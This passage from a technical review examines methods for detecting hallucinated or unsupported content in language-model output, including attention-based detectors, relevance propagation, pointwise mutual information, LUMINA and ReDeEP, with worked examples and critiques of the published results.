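| LEMON with attention but no probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback Lens performed close to chance, and even the raw token probability did better. Adding attention to the probabilities raised LEMON's score from 0.645 to 0.694, so attention does provide some information that transfers between models. The gain is modest, and a detector with that score would still miss many hallucinations or flag many sound passages. Some of the ground-truth labels are also uncertain, because Qwen2.5-32B supplied them for models that RAGTruth does not cover.

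LEMON must detect more than attention to the source. When ten other models answered general-knowledge questions with no document to consult, its AUROC was 0.677, almost the same as before, whereas token probability reached only 0.538. The network must therefore be detecting some pattern in the attention that accompanies errors in general.

Newer model designs limit all these methods, because most layers in models such as Qwen3.5 have no attention weights of the usual kind to examine.

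### Attention to the preceding token

One such general pattern may be a drop in attention to the preceding token. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. It answered a falcon, but the correct answer was gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 had put a lot of weight on the preceding token throughout the answer, but the weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Most other heads put little weight on the preceding token at any point, so averaging over all heads hid the change.

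Their method, Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ), needs no labelled training data. In each layer, it selects the head that puts the most weight on the preceding token, averaged over the answer. It then gives every token a confidence, *c*, which depends on the token's probability, *p*, the selected head's attention to the preceding token, *a*, and the confidence of that preceding token:

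*c*ᵢ = α*p*ᵢ + (1 − α) *a*ᵢ *c*ᵢ₋₁

The first token's confidence, *c*, is its probability. The software averages −ln *c* over the answer at each layer and takes the highest average from the middle third of the layers. The setting α controls the probability's weight, and when α is 1, the method becomes the ordinary length-adjusted probability.

The researchers used an α of 0.2 for base models, which have had no training as assistants. Suppose "exports" has a probability of 0.95 and the preceding token has a confidence of 0.8. If the selected head gives the preceding token an attention weight of 0.5, the confidence of "exports" is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.51. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.25. So RAUQ can flag a word that the model wrote with a high probability, which no score based on probabilities alone could do. For instruction-tuned models, however, the researchers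 set α to 0.9. In the same example this gives 0.90 and 0.86, so the drop in attention hardly matters. (They also replace the probability with a score based on entropy for these models, but the attention still has the same small weight.)

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on 12 datasets for question answering, summarization and translation. They measured how much the average quality of the answers rose when the system discarded the most uncertain ones, on a scale from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect choice. With Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413. An older score based only on attention weights reached 0.144, even when restricted to RAUQ's selected heads, so most of RAUQ's performance depends on the probabilities and on carrying confidence forward from token to token. But removing attention from the formula often made the results substantially worse. RAUQ added less than 1% to the running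 time, while semantic entropy added 450%.

Neither RAUQ's score nor its evaluation directly measures whether the source supports an answer. The quality measures mostly compare an answer with a reference answer, and many of the questions came without a document. When RAUQ assigned low uncertainty to a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, the answer was usually a common misconception. Likewise, RAUQ could miss an unsupported explanation such as "driven by exports", because the phrase follows so naturally that attention to the preceding token might never drop.

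RAUQ's finding conflicts with the simplest version of the lookback idea. Attention weights add up to one, so when a head puts less weight on the preceding token, it must put more elsewhere, possibly on the source. That head's lookback ratio could then rise just as the model makes an error. This would fit the heads in Llama 2 for which attention to the answer was a good sign, although nobody has shown that they are the same kind of head.

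### Errors about the source and gaps in knowledge

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, changed RAUQ to measure attention to the source by replacing attention to the preceding token with the average attention to all input tokens. They then compared the result with semantic entropy on two types of error. They call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the input or goes beyond it, and extrinsic if it has no basis in the model's training data. Under these definitions, "driven by exports" would be intrinsic, whereas it was extrinsic under those of Maynez and colleagues.

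The researchers tested extrinsic errors with questions about facts in Wikipedia and about things that do not exist. Semantic entropy performed best on these because the models' invented answers varied from sample to sample. They tested intrinsic errors with passages that lacked the answer, contradicted well-known facts or contradicted themselves. Sampling worked poorly on these because the models kept giving similar wrong answers. On the self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 for Qwen2.5-7B, slightly worse than guessing, while the version of RAUQ that averages attention over the input had 0.722.

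This supports the earlier conclusion that sampling misses stable errors, but it is weaker evidence that attention to the source reveals unsupported content. The original RAUQ, which uses only attention to the preceding token, scored 0.709 on the same passages. Averaging attention over both the input and the answer gave 0.722, the same as averaging over the input alone. Hajji and colleagues attribute this to the attention weights being very small.

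Judging by the formula, the weights may be too small to matter. If the input has 400 tokens, the average weight per token cannot exceed 1/400, or 0.0025, so the attention term is close to zero and *c* is close to α*p* for every token after the first. Taking −ln *c* then adds a constant, ln(1/α), to the score of each of those tokens. With an α of 0.2, the constant is 1.61, so the average rises by 1.45 for a ten-token answer and does not change for a one-token answer. The score would then be close to the length-adjusted probability plus a penalty for longer answers. Length-adjusted probability alone had an AUROC of 0.504 on these passages, so some of the improvement to 0.722 may come from answer length. The researchers chose α to maximize the AUROC on the same benchmarks, which would also have favoured values that raised the AUROC through answer length.

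### Function words and rewordings

If supported words also drew little attention to the source, these detectors would produce false alarms on harmless wording. This is most likely for function words such as "by" and "the", because grammar often determines them. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on a German-to-English translation system that predates today's large language models and whose attention covered only the source sentence. For one output word at a time, they used three methods to move attention away from the source word that had received the most. The system still produced the same word under at least one method in 68% of cases for function words and 21% for content words, such as nouns and verbs.

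The researchers conclude that function words depend more on the text already written, but still need some information from the source. When they set all attention to zero, only 9% of the function words remained, all of them commas. Some content words were also easy to predict without the right source word, including 79% of the uses of "thing". Low attention to the source can therefore occur with any predictable word, whether or not the source supports it.

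More recent work on images suggests that function words can also draw on the source. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) mapped which parts of a photograph influenced each word of a caption, using only the heads with the largest estimated effect on that word instead of averaging over all of them. In a caption about a woman in a green vest leading a horse, the map for the "a" before "horse" already highlighted the animal. The model seems to use the image for the coming noun while it is still generating the article. These maps show where the influence comes from but not how strong it is overall, so "a" could still draw less on the image than "horse" does. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* treats low attention to the image as normal for tokens it classifies as part of the model's reasoning.

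Rewording is harder to assess. A model that copies "climbed" from the source can use heads that specialize in repeating earlier tokens, but these heads are less useful for turning "climbed" into "rose". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that disabling 32 of these copying heads in each of several models led three of the models to paraphrase the text instead of repeating it. The paraphrases still depended on the source, so the models must have accessed it through other heads. A detector that relied on the copying heads would probably mistake such a paraphrase for unsupported content.

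Researchers can easily overlook the attention heads involved in paraphrasing. According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), the standard test for retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long text, counts only exact copying. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) adds that the amount of attention can mislead. In its example, a model must answer "Yuki" from a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to the answer, while another puts only 0.08 there and clearly pushes the model towards "Yuki". An attention weight shows how much a head reads from a token, but the head's effect also depends on what it passes on, and later layers may lose that information.

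Lookback Lens could in principle learn to handle rewording, because it uses all the attention heads and its training data included supported paraphrases. Chuang and colleagues did not report separate results for copied and reworded text, so their AUROCs do not show whether it does. A direct test would keep the source and the position in the answer fixed, and compare a copied sentence ("Revenue climbed 12%"), a reworded one ("Turnover went up 12%") and an unsupported one ("Exports went up 12%"). If the reworded sentence scored like the unsupported one, the detector would be measuring how closely the wording follows the source.

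## How much does the source actually change the output?

Attention weights show which tokens a model attends to, but not how those tokens affect its output. To find out whether the source influenced a word, researchers can estimate each earlier token's relative contribution to that word, or change the source and record how the model's predictions change. Much of this work began in machine translation, where the source is a sentence in another language.

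### Layerwise relevance propagation

Layerwise relevance propagation divides the credit. It starts with the score the model gives its most probable next token and passes that score back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. Each unit hands all its credit to the units that fed into it. If *R*ⱼ is the credit of unit *j*, then unit *i* in the layer below receives

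*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ *R*ⱼ, where Σᵢ *v*ᵢⱼ = 1

The shares *v* that a unit distributes add up to one, so every layer has the same total credit (the conservation rule).

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted the method to transformers and gave credit only for positive contributions. Suppose a unit with a credit of 0.6 has three inputs, and multiplying each input by the weight of its connection gives 3, 1 and −2. The negative input gets nothing. The other two split the credit three to one, which gives them 0.45 and 0.15. Some steps, such as softmax, are not simple sums, so the researchers replaced them with linear approximations. They then scaled the total to one, so that for every output token

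*R*(source) + *R*(generated tokens) = 1

The lookback ratio compares averages per token, whereas the source share is a fraction of the total credit. If "exports" had a source share of 0.3, the generated tokens would have the other 0.7. Stored knowledge has no share of its own, because the rule divides credit only among tokens. If "driven by" led the model to produce "exports" from knowledge stored in its weights, the credit would go to "driven by".

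Voita and her co-authors applied this to an English-to-French system and found that the source's share fell as the translation grew longer. When they replaced the beginning of the translation with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position, even when the unrelated text was a single token. Minimum risk training, which other researchers had found to reduce hallucinations, raised the source's share.

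These results suggested that a translation system hallucinates when it relies too much on its own text and too little on the source. The evidence was indirect because the system had not written the unrelated words itself. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used ALTI+, a different way of dividing credit, and also found a drop in the source's share. But it too provoked the hallucinations, by inserting a meaningless token into the translation.

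### Does a low source share predict hallucination?

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested this idea on hallucinations that a translation system had produced itself. They altered English sentences slightly, by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting a token at the beginning, and had the system translate both versions into Chinese. They kept 2,200 pairs in which the original sentence's translation was reasonable and the altered sentence's translation had almost nothing in common with it. In one pair, adding a few misspellings to a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad changed its translation into a notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

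The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have come from the unrelated beginnings, which do not resemble real output. Another possible reason is that relevance propagation counts any influence, including a harmful one, such as a misspelt word that causes a hallucination.

How credit moved within the source was more informative. In a sound translation, credit shifts from one part of the source to another as the system works through the sentence. In the hallucinations, it stayed on the same few tokens, often those at the beginning. The researchers measured this by comparing how credit was spread over the source in neighbouring stretches of the output. They trained a very small classifier on altered sentences and tested it on 831 translations of unaltered ones. Bilingual annotators had labelled these translations.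 The table shows AUROCs.

| Information given to the classifier | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all measurements | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Relevance, without the measure of movement | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| Attention weights, all measurements | 0.701 | 0.686 |

Relevance did far better than attention here, but the researchers averaged the attention weights over all heads, which can hide what individual heads do. The test also covered only severe errors, in which large parts of the output had nothing to do with the source. A translation with a few unfaithful phrases counted as free of hallucination, so an otherwise accurate sentence with an unsupported "driven by exports" at the end would have too.

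A low source share did predict some natural hallucinations in an earlier study. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used ALTI+ to measure the source's share in 3,415 German-to-English translations, 323 of them hallucinated, and averaged it over each translation. This average detected translations with no support in the source with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.935 for the system's own length-adjusted probability. For all hallucinations, the two AUROCs were much closer, at 0.849 and 0.830. Dale and colleagues think averaging may explain the drop, because one invented phrase hardly changes the average for a long sentence.

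The two studies divided credit differently and looked at different kinds of hallucination, so it isn't clear which difference caused the disagreement. A very low share for the source seems to be good evidence that a translation system has stopped using it, but a normal share is little reason to trust the output.

The signal is weaker still in language models that answer from documents. *LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) applied relevance propagation to answers by two Llama 2 models in RAGTruth. On average, sound answers drew more on the retrieved text than unsound ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. A simple threshold classified about 60% of the 7B model's answers correctly, and slightly under 60% of the 13B model's. Calling every 13B answer sound would have done at least as well, at 59.7%.

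### Removing one word at a time

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation*, measured influence more directly. A simultaneous translation system starts writing before it has the whole sentence. In the version they studied, it reads *k* words, writes one, reads another, writes another, and so on. For each output word, they switched off the earlier words one at a time and recorded how much the output word's probability changed. They took the largest change on each side and divided:

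target-to-source ratio = largest change from a generated word / largest change from a source word

Suppose that removing "12" from the revenue source lowers the probability of "12" in the answer by 0.38, and that no generated word changes it by more than 0.10. The ratio is 0.26. If removing "driven" lowers the probability of "exports" by 0.60, while no source word changes it by more than 0.02, the ratio is 30. (These numbers are invented.)

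The hallucination rate rose with this ratio, most steeply when the system had read little of the source. For words that were not hallucinated, the ratio was often between 0.8 and 1.2, so the two sides had about equal influence. Zhong and colleagues then tried to make the system rely less on earlier words by replacing some of the correct ones with its own predictions during training. The hallucination rate fell only from 31.3% to 30.9% when the system started after one word, and from 15.2% to 13.8% when it started after nine. The training removed some hallucinated words with a high ratio but added others with a low one.

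Their definition of hallucination makes its link with the ratio hard to interpret. An output word counts as hallucinated if an alignment program cannot match it to any source word read so far. Even when the whole source sentence was available, 11.5% of output words had no match. Some of these are probably words that English grammar requires and German leaves out, and such words depend heavily on the text around them. Part of the link may therefore come from harmless wording.

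### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Removing the entire source shows how much it matters as a whole. The usual comparison is a log ratio, also called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = ln *p*(token | source, earlier tokens) − ln *p*(token | earlier tokens)

The table applies it to the revenue example with invented probabilities. In the last row, the source also states that exports drove the growth.

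| Token | Probability with source | Probability without source | Log ratio | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.7 | No |
| rose | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.22 | Yes |
| exports | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | No |
| exports, named in the source | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Yes |

The source makes "12" twenty times as likely. The log ratio measures this change, which makes it a clear improvement on scores that ignore the source. CCP, for example, gave "12" the worst score in the sentence and did not flag "exports", whereas the log ratio flags "exports" and not "12".

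The score can also be high for a wrong token and low for a supported one. "15" scores almost as high as "12" because a model that misreads a report is still responding to it. A predictable token can never score high. Since no probability exceeds one, the log ratio cannot exceed −ln *p*(token | earlier tokens), which is 0.05 for "exports", so the score stays close to zero whether or not the source names exports.

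### The two-model test

Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, compared two models to find unsupported content in training data. Her data, WikiBio, pairs tables of facts from Wikipedia with the opening sentences of biographies, and 62% of these sentences contain information that the table lacks. She trained two models of the same design on the same sentences. One saw the table and the other did not. A token counts as unsupported if it meets both of these conditions:

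- The model with the table would have chosen a different token.
- The model without the table gave the actual token a higher probability.

Suppose a table lists a person's profession as writer but gives no nationality, and the sentence reads "is a french writer". After "is a", the model with the table predicts "writer". The model without the table gives some probability to nationalities because they often come next in biographies. "French" therefore meets both conditions. A birth month that appears in the table meets neither, since only the model with the table has the information to predict it.

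The score for a sentence is the share of its tokens that count as unsupported. Filippova labelled each training sentence with one of five bands based on this score, then trained a new model on the labelled data. When generating text, she gave the model the label for the lowest-scoring band. People judged 66% of its sentences faithful, compared with 51% for an ordinary model, and its sentences covered as many facts from the table as the ordinary model's did.

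She also tried a simpler score, the share of words in a sentence that do not appear in the table. This raised faithfulness further, to 76%, but the sentences covered slightly fewer facts. The simpler score also penalizes inference. For example, one sentence calls a man a "footballer and manager", and his table has no entry for occupation but lists his clubs and his years as a manager. The simpler score for this sentence is high, while the two-model score is zero. So comparing the two models' predictions can avoid penalizing some rewording that the simpler score penalizes.

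The test can count a synonym as unsupported. This would happen if a human writer had used "increased" where the model with the source ranked "rose" first, and the model without the source gave "increased" a slightly higher probability than the model with the source did. The test would also miss "exports" in the running example, because the model with the source ranks that word first too. It cannot flag anything in text that the model with the source generated by greedy decoding, since every token is then that model's first choice. It suits text by other writers, which is what Filippova used it for.

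### Changing the choice of words

Other researchers have used the log ratio while a model writes. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reasoned that an uncertain model falls back on phrases that are common in general. Their method, conditional PMI, leaves the model alone while it is confident. When the entropy of the next token passes a threshold τ, it subtracts a penalty for tokens that a separate language model finds likely without the source:

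score = ln *p*(token | source, earlier tokens) − λ ln *p*(token | earlier tokens), if entropy ≥ τ

Below the threshold, only the first term counts. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. Applying the penalty at every token made the summaries noticeably less similar to the reference summaries, so the researchers restricted it.

They tested the idea on the 500 news summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. With BART, the stronger of their two models, average entropy was 3.1 at the first token of a hallucinated passage and 2.4 at tokens that were not hallucinated. As this difference would predict, the penalty fell mainly on the start of hallucinated passages, lowering the scores of their first tokens by 0.13 on average. But it lowered the scores of hallucinated tokens in general by 0.07, the same as for tokens that were not hallucinated. In new summaries by BART, the penalty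 brought hardly any practical gain, as one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227.

This fits Snel and Oh's finding that uncertainty signals the first hallucinated token but few of the later ones. It also means conditional PMI would probably leave "exports" unchanged, since the entropy there is only 0.2 nats.

### LUMINA

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) combines a comparison of predictions with a measure of stored knowledge. It replaces the retrieved documents with documents retrieved for another question, rather than deleting them, which keeps the form of the prompt. A request to summarize a missing document is odd in itself, and that alone could change the predictions.

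LUMINA compares the two next-token distributions by meaning as well as by probability. Its distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses each token's embedding:

MMD² = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

Here *a* and *a*′ are random draws from the predictions with the retrieved documents, *b* and *b*′ are draws from the predictions with the random ones, and E is the average over such draws. The similarity *k* of two tokens is (1 + the cosine of the angle between their embeddings) / 2. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. If the model gives all the probability to one token with the retrieved documents and to another with the random ones, the formula reduces to one minus the cosine. A switch from "rose" to "increased" with a cosine of 0.8 would score 0.2, while a switch between unrelated words with a cosine of 0.1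 would score 0.9.

Using embeddings should keep harmless changes of wording from looking like effects of the source. But figures such as "12" and "15" may also have similar embeddings, in which case the measure would understate a real change of content.

To estimate the use of stored knowledge, LUMINA examines how late in the network the model settles on its prediction. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Let *p* be the final probability of the most probable token, *p*ₗ its probability at layer *l*, and *H*ₗ the entropy of the predictions at that layer. The score, summed over all layers except the last, is

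rate = Σ *l* (1 − min(*p*ₗ / *p*, 1)) / Σ (*l* / *H*ₗ)

If the token has no probability before layer 10 and its full probability from then on, the numerator is 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If the token emerges only at layer 30, the numerator is 435. The denominator adjusts for how uncertain each layer is. The researchers interpret a high rate as heavy use of stored knowledge, reasoning that later layers are still adding information. This inference is uncertain because attention in those layers can also bring in information from the source.

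They checked both measures against four expectations, using more than 65,000 tokens. The documents' effect should be larger when the model wrote its answer with documents than without them, and larger in summaries than in question answering. The model should use stored knowledge more when it has no documents, and more when it turns data into text than when it summarizes. All four expectations held for all four models. But with so many tokens, even small average differences are statistically significant, so these checks do not show that the measures are reliable for single tokens.

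The hallucination score for an answer is half the rate minus half the distance, averaged over the answer's tokens. The table compares the score's AUROC with that of length-adjusted entropy and of ReDeEP, an earlier detector that uses selected attention heads and layers.

| Model and dataset | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
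| Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B, RAGTruth | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B, HalluRAG | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 13B, HalluRAG | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B, HalluRAG | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

LUMINA's largest lead over the best competing method was 0.13, for Llama 2 13B on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. But the HalluRAG results rest on few cases, since the reported precision and recall imply about 79 answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were hallucinated. On RAGTruth, which is much larger, LUMINA's lead over ReDeEP ranged from 0.05 to slightly below zero, and for Mistral the Focus score, which uses only probabilities and attention, did a little better than LUMINA.

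LUMINA also has trouble detecting small unsupported additions to otherwise grounded text. Yeh, Li and Mallick had GPT-5 classify the causes of 50 missed hallucinations, and it attributed 64% to summaries that were mostly grounded. The grounded tokens lowered the average score, as in Dale's translations. Readers would want a detector to catch a ten-word invention at the end of a good summary.

### Does the token carry a claim?

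Scoring each token separately would avoid the averaging but bring back the problem of wording. "Rose" has a log ratio of 0.22 and "exports" has a log ratio of 0, so both depend little on the source. The writer could have chosen several other verbs instead of "rose", and the model would have written "exports" about almost any company.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the same overlap when they applied relevance propagation to Llama 2's answers. Connecting words, such as "the" and "which", relied mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while words with real content also drew on the distant source text. Hallucinated words had content but, like connecting words, relied mostly on earlier words in the sentence. The researchers conclude that a model hallucinates when it treats a word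 with content like a connecting word.

A low-scoring token therefore needs a second test to determine whether it carries a claim. Hu, Li and colleagues average relevance over only nouns, verbs, noun phrases, names and negations. Their method then finds the passages that most influenced each part of the answer and compares them with that part using AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether two texts agree. On RAGTruth, the method's F1 for recognising sound answers was 0.77 for Llama 2 7B and 0.82 for the 13B model, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 for LRP4RAG, which includes the connecting words. The word filter may account for only part of the improvement, because AlignScore compares the texts directly.

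Sorting words by grammatical type removes "by" but keeps both "rose" and "exports". A more precise test would be whether a plausible alternative changes the claim. Replacing "rose" with "increased" doesn't change it, but replacing "exports" with "acquisitions" does. CCP makes a similar comparison but weights the alternatives by their probability, which is why it didn't flag "exports". The test here should leave out the probabilities and count any alternative with a different meaning, even if it doesn't contradict the original.

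A detector that looks for both a low log ratio and a change of claim would flag "exports" but not "rose". It would also flag "exports" when the source names exports as the cause, because the model would have written the word even without the source. To tell whether the source supports "exports", the detector has to compare the claim with the source.

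## Can reliance on retrieved text be told from reliance on stored knowledge?

If a model would write "exports" with or without the company report, its predictions don't show whether the word came from the report or from training. However, the model draws on the report through attention heads and on stored knowledge mainly through feed-forward layers. Several detectors, including LUMINA, are designed to measure the two separately.

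### ReDeEP's two scores

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, define one score for each route, on the assumption that the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. The external context score measures the use of the source. For one attention head and one new token, the software calculates it as follows:

1. Find the 10% of source tokens that get the most weight from the head.
2. Average the hidden states that the model's last layer produced for those tokens.
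3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between this average and the last layer's hidden state for the new token.

The score is close to 1 if the new token's hidden state resembles those of the tokens the head attended to. Since the comparison uses hidden states instead of spellings, "rose" could get a high score when compared with "climbed". But "15" might also get a high score when compared with "12", because both are percentages in similar sentences.

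The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the predicted words. The logit lens, which LUMINA also uses, converts the hidden states just before and just after the layer into two next-token distributions, *p* and *q*. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

JSD = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2

H is the entropy. The divergence is zero if the layer leaves the predictions unchanged, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a layer raises "exports" from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers "acquisitions" from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is 0.28. A layer that made the same shift from "climbed" to "rose" would also score 0.28, so a change of wording counts as much as a change of content.

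Sun and colleagues calculated both scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat on RAGTruth's training set. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average external context score in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination were often copying heads, which tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to. Parametric knowledge scores were higher in hallucinated answers, especially in the later layers.

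These are differences between group averages, so the researchers also interfered with the model to look for a causal link. They replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers, and in a separate test multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers. Interfering with the selected components changed the probability of truthful answers significantly more than interfering with the controls.

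The experiment shows that the selected heads and layers matter for producing truthful answers. It is weaker evidence about how hallucinations arise. A tenfold increase is a drastic change, and a truthful sentence can also become less probable because a rewording of it becomes more probable. A milder intervention acted only when a token's hallucination score passed a threshold, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the selected layers. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those produced without the intervention, and its judgments suggested that the intervention reduced hallucination somewhat.

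### Information lost after the model attends to it

A low external context score may mean either that the head attended to the wrong part of the source, or that it attended to the right part but the information was lost before the final layer. Sun and colleagues examined answers in which Llama-2-7B had hallucinated. They split each source into passages and found the one that received the most attention as the model generated the hallucinated words. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether that passage was relevant, that is, whether it could show the conflict between the answer and the source.

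The passage was relevant in 77.5% of cases, so the model usually attended to the right information but failed to carry it into its output. In the revenue example, a head would attend to "climbed 12%" while the model wrote "rose by 15%". The researchers suggest that copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of tokens that other heads have copied, may be responsible.

This is a serious problem for detectors based on attention weights alone. The lookback ratio depends only on where the attention goes, so it could look normal in most of these cases. The external context score has a better chance of catching them because it also depends on the model's final state.

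The percentages make the split look more certain than it is. GPT-4o received a description of each conflict along with the passage, which may have encouraged it to answer yes. Repeating the test with randomly chosen passages would show how often it did so by chance. The test also works better for contradictions than for additions. When a model adds "driven by exports", for example, the source has no passage about the cause of the growth for the model to attend to or stop attending to.

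### How well ReDeEP detects hallucinations

ReDeEP combines the two scores in a linear formula and averages the result over the answer's tokens:

hallucination score = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

The first sum covers selected feed-forward layers, and the second covers selected attention heads. Sun and colleagues set α to 1 and used validation data to choose β, the heads and the layers. For Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, they chose ten layers and one head.

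The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth for this token-by-token version, for each score alone, and for two kinds of competitor.

| Model | Both scores | External context only | Parametric knowledge only | Perplexity | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

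ReDeEP did far better than perplexity, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. The paper lists identical perplexity results for the two Llama 2 models, to four decimal places and on two datasets, so at least one set is probably wrong. The best competing methods came much closer. For Llama 2 7B, the strongest was RAGAS, which uses GPT-4o mini to split the answer into statements and check each against the source. Its AUROC was within 0.004 of ReDeEP's.

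Adding the parametric knowledge score to the external context score raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, so these results provide little evidence about whether excessive use of stored knowledge causes hallucinations.

Sun and colleagues also built a version that works on longer segments. For each segment of the answer, it finds the source segment that gets the most attention and compares the two with a separate embedding model. Its AUROCs were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.73. This version uses attention mainly to choose the source segment, and the comparison itself is between two pieces of text.

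ReDeEP did less well on longer sources. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on TRIVIA+, a collection of answers whose sources average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for the question-answering part of RAGTruth. With Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP's F1 was 0.63 on RAGTruth and 0.54 on TRIVIA+. It could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because the text was too long. Source length may not explain the whole drop, since three other models had written the TRIVIA+ answers and Llama only read them.

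### Using a small model to check a larger one

ReDeEP needs hidden states and attention weights, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, tried to get around this by having Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, read answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. They calculated ReDeEP's scores inside the small model and used them to judge the larger model's answers.

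Both models answered questions about the financial reports of large American companies. An existing hallucination detector and two language models then labelled the answers. The researchers kept only the 1,852 answers on which at least one of the two labelling models agreed with the detector, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, so each sentence had 448 external context scores and 28 parametric knowledge scores. Tan and colleagues found no link between copying heads and hallucination in Qwen, whereas ReDeEP had found one in Llama. They therefore started with all the heads and automatically removed redundant scores, which left 341. They trained a support vector classifier on these scores to label each sentence as hallucinated or not, and counted an answer as hallucinated if any of its sentences was.

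| Detector | Precision, Qwen's answers | Recall, Qwen's answers | Precision, GPT-4.1 mini's answers | Recall, GPT-4.1 mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's internals | 64% | 90% | 63% | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 70% | 20% | 79% | 31% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 77% | 93% | 92% | 66% |

On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the classifier had an F1 of 0.75 and GPT-5 had 0.77, but they made different mistakes. The reported percentages imply that 83 of the answers were hallucinated. The classifier caught 78 of them and wrongly flagged 46 other answers, while GPT-5 caught 55 and wrongly flagged 5. The small model's own verdicts missed most of the hallucinations, so its internals contain more information than its verdicts do.

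It is less clear what the classifier measures. Qwen's feed-forward layers hold Qwen's stored knowledge, so they cannot show whether GPT-4.1 mini took a figure from the report or from memory. Tan and colleagues argue that a grounded answer should draw more on the source than on stored knowledge in any model, so one model's signals can be used to assess another's answers. A simpler explanation is that the classifier detects how well the answer fits the source. Tan and colleagues used the segment version of the external context score, which compares the answer's text with the source's. This comparison could work whoever wrote the answer, without any information about where the words came from.

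### Dividing a token's probability among seven origins

ReDeEP's two scores leave out the question, the generated tokens and other parts of the network. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, account for a token's entire probability. Their method defines Φ(*h*) as the probability the token would have if the model converted the intermediate hidden state *h* directly into predictions. The contribution of each component is the change in Φ when that component updates the state. The changes add up to the final probability:

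*P* = Φ(initial state) + Σ (change from attention + change from feed-forward) + change from final normalization

The sum runs over the layers. The initial state is the embedding of the most recent token, and the final normalization rescales the last hidden state before the model makes its prediction. The total is exact because each step starts from the value where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel. A contribution is negative if the component makes the token less likely.

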